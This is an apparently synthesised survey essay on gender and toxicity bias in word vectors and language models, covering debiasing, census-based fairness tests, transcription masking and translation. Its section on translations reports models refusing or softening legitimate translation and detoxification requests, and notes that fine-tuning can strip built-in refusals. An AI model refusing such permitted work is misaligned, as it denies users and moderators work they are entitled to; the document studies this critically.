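Bolukbasi and colleagues worried most about programs that use word vectors where users can't see them. Suppose someone searches for a computer science student at a university, and two students' web pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. The vectors place computing terms closer to men's names, so a search engine that relies on them could rank John's page above Mary's without showing the user an offensive sentence.

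### Subtracting gender

To correct the vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues first looked for a direction that stands for gender. They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", computed the difference within each pair and found the direction that these differences mostly share. Call it g, a vector of length one. For any word with vector v, the inner product v·g measures how far the word leans along that direction, and the correction removes the lean:

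v' = v − (v·g)g

An invented example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let g be (1, 0), so that the first number stands for gender and the second for everything else. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to "he" is 0. Since v·g is 0.6, the correction subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8), which the program stretches back to length one as (0, 1). The similarity of "nurse" is now 0.6 to both pronouns. (A "surgeon" at (−0.6, 0.8) would land on exactly the same point, but real vectors have 299 other dimensions to keep the two jobs apart.)

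The method does not remove gender from words such as "queen" and "brother", which are gendered by definition. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and this step removes that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that keeps more of the original vectors.

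Equal distance from "he" and "she" is a normative standard. It doesn't come from the corpus. Nor does it come from employment figures, since it applies equally to jobs done mostly by women and jobs done mostly by men. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that people should correct society and leave the vectors alone. They answered that better vectors might help society "in a small way", and that software should at least not make matters worse. Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, quotes this answer with some sympathy but argues that every such correction needs a norm and that no norm is neutral.

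The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had raised a similar worry in a blog post within days of the 2016 paper (Bryson 2016). She accepted that people absorb language from what they read, so corrected text might gradually change how they talk and even think. Academics, editors and bodies such as the Académie française had long influenced usage in this way, but Bryson asked, "Do we want new norms set now by technology companies?"

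### The case against deleting associations

Bryson was then working with two colleagues on a study of the same problem, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which appeared in the journal Science. A longer draft from the previous August, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), sets out the method and the argument in more detail.

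Their test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured the similarity between word vectors instead of speed. For each flower or insect word, they took its average similarity to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, and subtracted its average similarity to another set, such as unpleasant ones. They then took the difference between the average results for flowers and insects and divided it by the standard deviation of the results across all the flower and insect words.

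The gap for flowers and insects was 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. Men's names were closer than women's to words about careers, and women's names were closer to words about family, with a gap of 1.81. These figures cannot be compared directly with results from people, because the "subjects" in the vector test are words. They may also be too high, since *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

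Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then measured how much closer the vectors for 50 occupations were to female terms than to male ones, and compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US statistics. The correlation was 0.90. The vectors came from 840 billion words of web text, and nobody had given the program any employment figures.

That result is striking, but a correlation measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line, not whether they are equal. Suppose that three jobs are 10%, 50% and 90% female, and that a model describes workers in them as women 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The correlation is 1, the maximum, even though the model is off by 30 percentage points for two of the jobs.

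The draft uses these results to argue against deleting associations. People disagree about which ones are prejudices, and their views change. The vectors link mental illness with more unpleasant words than physical illness, as many people do, and it isn't obvious who should decide whether to correct that. The same association can also be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that judges job applicants shouldn't use the link between women and nursing, but a historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare deleting associations to altering what a machine perceives when the problem is how it acts, and conclude that "awareness is better than blindness". In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases as part of the language and stating explicitly which ones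 a system may act on.

This is close to the distinction between recognition and default output, and it has the same gap as Goldberg's later argument. It explains why a historian's model should keep the association, but not how to stop a hiring program from using it. The draft says that its alternative has no straightforward formula. It also suggests choosing training corpora with as little prejudice as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a model trained on such a corpus would not learn some of the associations the historian needs.

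### What the subtraction left behind

Two years before Goldberg defended descriptive models, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested in *Lipstick on a Pig* whether the correction removed gender from the vectors or only hid it. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards women and the 500 that leaned most towards men in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. A program that sorted these words into two groups by similarity separated them by their original lean with 99.9% accuracy before the correction and 92.5% after it. Guessing would give about 50%.

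They also trained a program on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female, then tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 98.25% of the time on the original vectors and 88.88% on the corrected ones. Another method, which confines gender to one number in each vector so that users can drop it, was even worse at removing the lean, since the program was still right 96.53% of the time.

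Correcting word embeddings for gender bias changes one direction and leaves the rest nearly as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and those words are still close to one another. A program that learned from biased hiring records could therefore mark down applicants whose CVs contain such words without using a pronoun.

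These experiments used the most strongly gendered words, where traces of gender are easiest to find. Some of the separation may also reflect subject matter. The words that leaned most towards women included "breastfeeding" and those that leaned most towards men included "training camp", and good word vectors should keep these apart for reasons other than stereotypes. Even so, Gonen and Goldberg show that equal distance from "he" and "she" is not enough to make a representation neutral, because most of the pattern remains even when the correction fully meets that definition of fairness.

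They dismiss gender analogies as "party tricks", and Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, explain what was wrong with the best-known ones. The usual program is not allowed to return any word in the question, so it cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "doctor", however strongly the vectors favour it. When the researchers removed this restriction, the program answered "doctor" and, for the famous analogy about computer programmers, "computer programmer".

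Without the ban on repeating words from the question, the program also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. It often just repeats one of those words, so "doctor" is poor evidence that the vectors are fair, just as "nurse" was poor evidence that they are biased. Nissim and colleagues also found that other researchers had searched the program's answers for offensive ones. In one published analogy about Christians and Muslims, the reported word ranked 7,172nd on average in the program's list of answers. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, but think analogies are the wrong way to measure them.

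### The text and the workforce as separate targets

After Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared word vectors with employment figures, "descriptive" could mean matching either the text or the workforce. The two can differ, much as GPT-3's link between Muslims and violence differed from the facts. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male nurse" appears several times more often than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Someone who only counted phrases might conclude that most nurses are men. The vectors correctly linked "nurse" with women because they draw on all the words around it.

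*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of feature films from several countries in which women were 15.7% of the doctors. In France and Norway, official statistics show that between 45% and 55% of doctors are women. A model that matched the films would make about one doctor in six a woman, while one that matched the French or Norwegian workforce would make about half of them women, in line with the ideal of an even split. For Norwegian bricklayers, more than 98% of whom are men, the workforce and the ideal are almost 50 percentage points apart.

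Those official statistics come from *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023), the first study to score language models on both counts. The researchers collected lists of occupations from the statistics agencies of France, Norway, the UK and the US, ranging from 235 French jobs to 3,325 British ones. They tested ten models of an older kind, which learn by filling in blanks in sentences. Each test sentence said that somebody had a certain job, with the subject left blank. The researchers added up, by gender, the probabilities of 28 words that could fill the blank, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the daughters". They averaged the results over six phrasings to get a female and a male share for each occupation.

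They called an occupation balanced if each gender's share was between 45% and 55%, and otherwise female-dominated or male-dominated. A model's normative score is the percentage of occupations for which its gender split was balanced. Its descriptive score is the percentage that it put in the same category as the official statistics did. The table gives five of the results and breaks down each descriptive score by the kind of job the model got right.

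| Model and statistics | Normative score | Descriptive score | From female-dominated jobs | From male-dominated jobs | From balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
| RoBERTa large, US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa large, UK | 0 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0 | 0 |
| NB-BERT base, Norway | 18.55 | 36.50 | 23.68 | 11.35 | 1.46 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0 | 34.10 | 0 |

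No model reached 20% on the normative score, while the descriptive scores ran from 34% to 49%. Touileb and colleagues conclude that most of the models describe the workforce adequately, but the results for each type of job suggest a weaker performance. RoBERTa got no male-dominated or balanced job right in either country, and a smaller version of it had exactly the same descriptive scores. Most likely, both versions treated nearly every occupation as female. If so, a program that always answered "mostly women" would score about 43% on the US list without using any information about jobs. BERT large, the best of the ten models, scored only six points higher.

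A model can also meet the ideal of an even gender split by accident. CamemBERT did so for about a tenth of French occupations, none of which are evenly split in France.

The categories also ignore how large a majority is. A model that made midwives 56% female would get full marks, although nearly all midwives are women. The wording of the test sentences matters too. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal found in an earlier study, *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (2022), that a small change could alter a model's behaviour. It's also unclear which country's workforce a model of English should match, since people write English in many countries.

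### When treating everyone alike gives the wrong answer

Many fairness tests don't specify whether a model's answers should match the world or improve on it. For example, researchers count the jobs that a model mentions after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call these correlation tests. They call a test descriptive if it asks for a fact, such as which groups are overrepresented among social and human service assistants, and normative if it asks for a value judgement, such as whether anyone should make a greater effort to recruit management analysts from a particular group.

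Of the 37 published sets of fairness tests covered in one review, 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model could pass those tests by ignoring group membership, but it would then get other questions wrong, such as those about US conscription law, which applies to men and not to women.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness is the number of times the model correctly singles out a group, divided by that number plus the times it wrongly singles one out in the second half.

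Difference awareness and contextual awareness can each mislead alone, so both are needed. Suppose a model always singles out some group and picks the right one in 900 of the first 1,000 questions. Its difference awareness is 0.90, but its contextual awareness is 900/1,900, or about 0.47. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness.

In late 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on well-known fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. When the researchers added instructions that developers had proposed for reducing bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then reply that neither women nor men were. An instruction about values had changed its answer to a factual question. This could harm the people the instruction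 is supposed to protect, since it is harder to investigate why women are rare in a profession if the model answers that they are not.

The opposite instruction, which encouraged models to notice differences, raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues' normative questions contain contested views, including on affirmative action, and they advise users to choose the question sets whose values they share rather than average across all eight.

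A model can also apply both standards to the same case. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a US hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated which one was the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of the two had performed surgery. Like the people in an earlier study, they combined the statistics and the new evidence almost as probability theory requires. But they condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and did so more harshly than people did.

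The charge of hypocrisy may be too strong. In at least 99% of trials, the models gave the share of nurses who perform surgery as exactly zero. If so, anyone who has operated must be the doctor, whatever their gender, and a person who still favoured the man would be wrong about the probabilities as well as offensive. It is also reasonable to use a statistic to answer a question about probabilities but object when somebody applies it to a colleague, as in Resnik's example of the nurse's clothes.

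### Answering a question and writing a script

Newer models can answer factual questions about occupations fairly well and still write text that doesn't match those answers. Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country, on a scale from −2 ("almost always men") to +2 ("almost always women"). Views differed between countries. For instance, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men.

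The survey adds people's beliefs about the workforce as another descriptive target. For the 12 paid occupations, the US answers correlated at 0.95 with official statistics. In India the correlation was only 0.42, although it was 0.89 for five jobs in the formal sector. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the gap to official surveys, which undercount women in informal work, so the beliefs may sometimes be more accurate than the statistics. But they recruited respondents through Facebook, and only 30 respondents were American.

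The researchers then tested eight models, from GPT-5.1 to small models adapted for African and Indian languages. When they asked the survey questions directly, the five general-purpose models' answers correlated with local people's at 0.81 on average. They also asked all eight models for films, podcasts, videos and images about, for example, an Indian person doing one of the jobs. These requests didn't mention gender, and the researchers recorded the gender of the main character. The average score moved 0.72 points towards men. In the general-purpose models, the male share across the 22 roles rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the generated media, and for cooks it rose from 16% to 79%.

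The size of the shift depended on the language of the request. For the three countries outside the US, it was small and not statistically significant in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but Hausa showed no such effect. A developer who tested only in English would miss most of the shift.

Some of the change comes from the method of scoring, because a character is a man or a woman, while an answer can be "most often women". When the researchers reduced the direct answers to three values as well, about three-quarters of the shift remained. Temperature may also contribute. They generated the media at a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 60/40 split into about 79/21. In a choice between "he" and "she", this could exaggerate a lean towards men but couldn't reverse a lean towards women. In a choice among names, it could. If a model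 gives six women's names a 10% chance each and one man's name a 40% chance, it favours women overall, but at this temperature the man would star in about 94% of the scripts. Kazemi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They suspect that the models are reproducing the media in their corpora, since studies of film and television find about three men for every woman. The only one of the eight models to shift towards women was UlizaLlama3, which its developers tuned on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. This supports the idea that training text matters. But nobody counted the characters in the corpora, so it is uncertain whether the scripts match the gender imbalance in that text or exaggerate it.

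Other research has found that models overrepresent women in stories, and the direction of gender bias seems to vary between models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten models short phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine ones to boys, though the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not hold under a stricter check. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. An instruction that corrects the bias in one of these models could therefore make another more biased.

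Kazemi and colleagues tried such instructions. Without one, the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local survey was 0.45. Asking for balanced representation lowered it to −0.22, and asking the model not to default to a male protagonist lowered it to −0.09, because the model now wrote too many women to match the survey. Telling models to match the country's actual demographics avoided this but didn't reliably improve any model's fit. The researchers ask "what is the right target?" and leave the choice to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected. The lower correlation is a failure only if the scripts are meant to match local beliefs. Checking for an even split would require counting the men and women in each role, since a model could reach half and half overall by making all the cooks men and all the engineers women.

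## Transcription, translation and dialogue: how the task changes the answer

A model writing a film script can make the nurse a man or a woman, but when a model transcribes a speech, the speaker has already made that choice. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) argue that how far a model can be corrected depends on what people are using it to do.

### The camera and the person

Deery and Bailey start by pointing out that people expect a camera to show what was in front of it, but expect each other to behave well. They imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. If it photographed a robbery, nobody could identify the robber. But nobody excuses a sexist remark on the grounds that it accurately reflects how the speaker's neighbours talk.

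Deery and Bailey treat the accurate camera as an ideal, and real cameras can fall short of it. They cite research on early Kodak colour film, which the company calibrated on a white model, so it reproduced darker skin badly. They warn that a corpus can have similar faults.

Deery and Bailey's dilemma is whether a language system should be more like the camera or the person. If developers correct an accurate model, they may withhold useful information, including evidence of injustice. If they leave it alone, it may spread bias. Its output can reach far more people than ever read the original text, and some of those people will write text that trains later models. Deery and Bailey call this amplification, but it can happen even if a pattern is no more common in the model's output than in its corpus.

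The dilemma arises only when an output is objectionable because it is accurate. Deery and Bailey name the four combinations of accuracy and correctness. The table applies these names to Suresh and Guttag's example of an image search for "CEO", with some invented figures and an assumed ideal of an even split.

| Name | Accurate? | Meets the ideal? | Women among real CEOs | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
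| Utopia-land | Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Dilemma-land | Yes | No | 5% | 5% |
| Fantasy-land | No | Yes | 5% | 50% |
| Disaster-land | No | No | 5% | 1% |

In Disaster-land, raising the share of women from 1% to 5% makes the results both more accurate and closer to the ideal, so there is no trade-off. Deery and Bailey suspect that the same is often true of real search engines. They cite Safiya Noble's work on how a search company's choices, and outsiders who game the rankings, distort results. In 2016, a Twitter user showed that a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned mostly police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned stock photographs of smiling young people. Deery and Bailey think such results are faults that can be fixed without a dilemma.

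This mostly postpones the problem. Once the share of women reaches 5%, somebody has to decide whether to go further, and Deery and Bailey concede in a note that a search engine that aimed for accuracy might still face the dilemma. They worry that by overrepresenting women, Google hides a disparity that people might want to correct. But a page of photographs is weak evidence for a percentage, and a search engine could show a mixed set of pictures and print the real figure beside them.

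### One sentence in four tasks

Deery and Bailey test their view on a sentence that people online often attribute to Aristotle: "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave." If someone says this aloud, a speech recogniser must write down those words. They compare this to watching a speech by Donald Trump with broken speakers and live captions. Captions that turned it into an eloquent defence of feminism would stop viewers holding him to account for what he said.

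A translator has slightly more freedom, because a sentence usually has several good translations, but if the original is sexist, all of them will be too. A program that captions images has even more freedom, because it can describe the same image in many ways. It should not caption a photograph of a woman kitesurfing "a disobedient wife", even if it saw that phrase in training.

A dialogue system has the most freedom. If a user asks how obedient a wife should be, Deery and Bailey think it should never answer with the sentence about slaves. If the user asks what Aristotle thought, it may report the view. Their suggested answer attributes the sentence to him, although they say in another note that the sentence seems to be a loose paraphrase of scattered passages in the *Oeconomica*. A careful system would mention that too, because repeating what people usually say about Aristotle isn't enough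 to report his view accurately.

The four tasks also show that "accurate" can mean two things, which can conflict. An accurate transcript records what one speaker said, while a language model's probabilities are accurate if they match how people in general use words. Suppose a recording is muffled, and the sound alone makes "he" twice as likely as "she". If the sentence is about a nurse, and the recogniser learned from a corpus in which "she" is nine times as common as "he" in such sentences, the combined odds are 9 to 2 in favour of "she". The recogniser will therefore write "she" with about 82% confidence. Relying on the corpus may make it right more often overall, but its mistakes will mostly be in sentences about male nurses. Reducing this bias would also make the transcripts of those sentences more faithful to the speaker.

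### Transcripts with words missing

Speech recognisers still don't reproduce speech exactly. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) tested an open-source system on spontaneous speech by young men who speak British English. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and around 60% of the errors were substitutions of one word for another. Readers can't easily spot a substitution if the new word makes sense.

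Errors of this kind matter to people who study offensive speech. *Echoes of Ideology* (2026) describes using speech recognition to study characters in Nazi propaganda films. The recognisers had trouble with older German words, names, dialects and Yiddish, and sometimes produced words no one had said when the speech was very quiet. Versions tuned on German did slightly better on words such as *Jude* ("Jew"), which are essential for studying antisemitism. The researchers still judged the transcripts good enough for their analysis.

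Some systems also hide words on purpose. YouTube's *Automatic captions on long-form videos and Shorts* describes a setting that by default replaces "potentially inappropriate words" with a blank in brackets. The Limping Chicken (2021), a deaf news site, reports that YouTube caused an outcry when it began doing this, and quotes the objection that captions should "type what is being said no matter what is being said". In May 2021, deaf and disabled campaigners made similar complaints about Instagram, whose automatic captions censored swear words. Viewers who can hear the video still hear the swearing, so the filter mainly affects those who rely on the captions.

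Speech recognisers make mistakes, which is a better argument for masking than politeness. Slashdot's *YouTube's Captions Insert Explicit Language In Kids' Videos* quotes a 2022 Wired report on a study of more than 7,000 videos from 24 popular children's channels. The captions of 40% of the videos contained a word from a broad list of 1,300 taboo terms, and about 1% contained one of 16 "highly inappropriate" words. The recogniser had added some of these words itself. A mask protects children from such errors and, unlike a milder substitute, shows readers that something is missing.

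But masking only the right words is difficult. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) presents a recogniser that masks hateful words as it transcribes. The recogniser sometimes masked harmless words and left hateful ones unmasked. Its developers also had to make it better at recognising slurs, because it can't mask a word it has transcribed incorrectly.

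### Translations that soften or refuse

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the rules that human translators followed for four collections of social media posts, inferring some of the rules from the translations. The rules differed on matters such as slang, capital letters and stretched-out words, but all four sets called for replacing a swear word with an equivalent one. Three also called for restoring swear words that the writer had disguised with asterisks, which makes the translation ruder than the original.

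Without instructions, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, tended to choose softer words. It translated a French post's complaint about a *casse-couille* wake-up, roughly a "ball-breaking" one, as "a rough awakening". When given rules to keep profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up". But the same rules could also make a translation less faithful, because they sometimes led the model to add swear words that were not in the source.

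Meta's Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused to translate. On one collection it refused 3% of requests when given no rules, and on two collections it refused up to 8% when given rules that included keeping profanity. Nishimwe and colleagues think the mention of profanity probably caused the increase.

Newer models may be more likely to refuse to translate offensive language. *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a talk at Tilburg University, compared Google Translate with Google's Gemini models on translating English subtitles that contained hate speech and slurs into Italian. Google Translate didn't soften the language. Early versions of Gemini neutralised or avoided some of it, and the latest versions tested, ending with Gemini 3, refused to complete the task. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't establish how common refusals are.

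Human translators soften language too. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* found that professional subtitlers most often deleted the swearing in two English-language films, while ChatGPT most often kept it. The study favours the subtitlers because they took Indonesian norms into account. That preference is reasonable for entertainment, but the same deletions would be a serious fault in a translated witness statement.

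Refusals can also make it harder to stop abuse. Moderators often lack a good detector of toxic text for a particular language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that translating posts into English and using an English detector could work better than ready-made detectors in 13 of 16 languages. But if the translation model refuses to translate a post because it is abusive, the abuse never reaches the detector. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on translation examples reduced refusals in every language tested, and none remained in a small sample that people checked by hand. Some outputs that a program had flagged as refusals were not refusals, and in the Levantine Arabic sample only 40% of the flagged outputs were.

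Developers have run into the same obstacle when teaching models to refuse dangerous requests in a new language, because they need examples of such requests in that language. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that language models often won't translate them, so the team sent the unsafe examples, about 5% of its data, to a conventional Google translation service.

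Other researchers argue that models should refuse more. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) points out that a person asked to translate harmful material might notice what it was and decline. In its translation tests, more than half of the harmful passages led to harmful responses. A model that did what Deery and Bailey ask of a translator could score badly on such a measure.

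The objection is stronger for dangerous instructions than for insults. Translating an insult tells readers what somebody said, but translating instructions for making a poison gives more people the means to make it. The camera analogy doesn't cover this case, because a photograph of a robbery doesn't usually help anyone commit one.

Tests that check only for added offence can miss softening. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured whether translation systems made harmless sentences more toxic, using a test set that covers 207 languages, and found little sign that they did. But a system that removed every slur could also pass this test, because the test sentences contain nothing offensive.

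### Pronouns that the source leaves open

A translator sometimes has to add information that the original doesn't contain. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". Google Translate used to turn *o bir doktor* into "he is a doctor" and the equivalent sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". The genders came from patterns in the translations the program had learned from.

In December 2018, Google Translate began to offer both feminine and masculine translations for some queries that left gender open. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced the change for Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English, and for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) explains how the Turkish-to-English system worked. One program checked whether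 a query left gender open, as about 10% of Turkish queries did. The translator then produced a feminine, a masculine and a default version. If a final check found that the feminine and masculine versions differed in anything besides gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user saw only the default.

These checks were so strict that the system offered both forms for only about 60% of the queries that needed them. In 2020, Google replaced it with a simpler method, which Johnson (2020) describes in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The new system translates the sentence once, and if the translation has added a gender, a second program rewrites the translation with the other gender. Google also extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

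Johnson defines bias as choosing a gender that the source leaves open. By this measure, the feature's reduction in bias for Turkish, compared with the system without it, rose from 60% to 95%. The definition is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide what share of doctors should be women, or to look up how many are. A user who knows the doctor can pick the right pronoun. Leaving that choice to the user avoids the dilemma, because the system neither repeats the stereotype nor hides anything in the source.

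The approach works best for short texts with a human reader. If a document mentions 20 people whose gender the text doesn't specify, there are 2^20, or more than a million, ways to assign "he" and "she". When a program translates without a human reader, nobody can choose between the versions. The early feature also covered few languages and sentence types. Slator, a translation trade publication, quotes the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove, who found that "I am beautiful" came out masculine in Spanish while "I am a beautiful surgeon" came out feminine.

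A system also shouldn't offer a choice when the context makes the gender clear. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) recommends using the context first and offering alternatives only if it leaves gender open. Deery and Bailey found that Google Translate failed to use the context. They translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, and the second sentence became "She is a nurse", although the Turkish still referred to a brother. They observe that "she" accurately reflects how people usually talk about nurses, but that doesn't help a translator, who has to describe John's brother.

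In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ignore such clues. They had models translate English sentences into Italian, where most nouns for professions must be masculine or feminine. In one typical sentence, an analyst consulted a librarian "because she knows a lot about books". For each pair of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", they checked whether the model got both genders right, which it can't do by always choosing the stereotypical one. They also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender the models chose when there was no clue.

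The three models have the same design and size. Llama 2 is a base model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on data that includes translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase post-trained on translation tasks.

| Model | Masculine when there is no clue | Correct when the clue is masculine | Correct when the clue is feminine | Both sentences in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
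| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

The masculine default is hard to judge by itself. Italian writers often use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know, so a model that does the same may be reproducing Italian usage accurately. Manna and colleagues didn't compare the models with human translators, the obvious benchmark. The low scores for sentences with "she" show a clearer failure, because the gender is clear in the English and the translation changes it.

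Post-training more than doubled accuracy for women, but accuracy for men fell. Manna and colleagues also examined attention, the weight a model puts on other words as it writes each new one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, although TowerBase's translations were no better. The model may have learned to attend to the pronoun before it learned to use it. Attention is only indirect evidence of this, and the researchers measured it on pairs the models got right. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

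### Control at the output, and who has it

Deery and Bailey think developers should usually leave a model's associations alone and control harm at the output, much as Goldberg would leave the decision to each application. They argue that corpora are too large to clean, and that corrections to word vectors reduce accuracy and may leave much of the bias in place. People who check a model for bias may also add their own biases.

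Their main comparison is with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, so that the panel can't see whether a violinist is a man or a woman. This is an odd example of control at the output, because the screen changes what the panel knows before it decides, and nobody edits the decision afterwards. The equivalent for a hiring program would be to remove gender from the applications, but other words may still reveal it, as with the corrected word vectors.

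Controlling outputs is also difficult when a company releases a base model for anyone to use. Deery and Bailey acknowledge that such a model can end up in "countless downstream applications" that its makers never hear about, and that this is why many researchers want to correct the model itself. They don't say who should add output controls. Developers need them for a chatbot but may not for a translator, and they don't have to tell the company which they are building.

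Putting the controls inside the model has a drawback, because the model may react to the words in a text and ignore the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech so that it kept its meaning but lost the hate, and they refused between 3% and 32% of the requests. Further training can also undo built-in controls. It stopped Llama-3.1-8B from refusing to translate toxic posts. The aim was to help moderators, but someone with worse intentions could try the same thing.

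Deery and Bailey say little about who should set a filter, and products differ. Google Translate lets the user choose between "he" and "she". YouTube lets the uploader decide whether to mask captions, and a deaf viewer has to accept the result. YouTube could instead keep the full transcript and let each viewer decide, with masking switched on for children. That would be control at the output in Deery and Bailey's sense, because the transcript would stay accurate whatever the viewer chose to see.

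## Toxic text and slurs: recognising what a model should not say

A system must recognise abuse before it can mask or block it. Goldberg argued in 2021 that a model trained without slurs would miss abusive messages, and researchers have since tested this by training similar models on different amounts of abusive text.

### What filtering costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). To vary the amount of abuse in the corpus, they used Perspective, a widely used program that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest. They also tried C4's list of "bad" words, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

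To test detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and checked how well it classified new ones. To test output, they gave the models prompts likely to draw out abuse and scored the responses with Perspective. The table shows the average change for models trained on C4, relative to one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic output |
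|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Any with a listed word | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering weakened detection, but much less than it reduced toxic output. With the strictest filter, scores on two of the four detection tests fell by only one or two percent. The other two tests came from DynaHate, a collection of examples meant to fool detectors, and their scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Early exposure to abusive text seems to matter most for detecting abuse that is hard to spot.

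The loss of text is unlikely to be the main reason the models got worse at detection. The strictest filter discarded 39% of the corpus, but a different filter, which removed low-quality pages, improved detection even when it discarded more than half. The word list worsened detection as much as the 0.5 cut-off did and removed nearly as much text, but reduced toxic output less.

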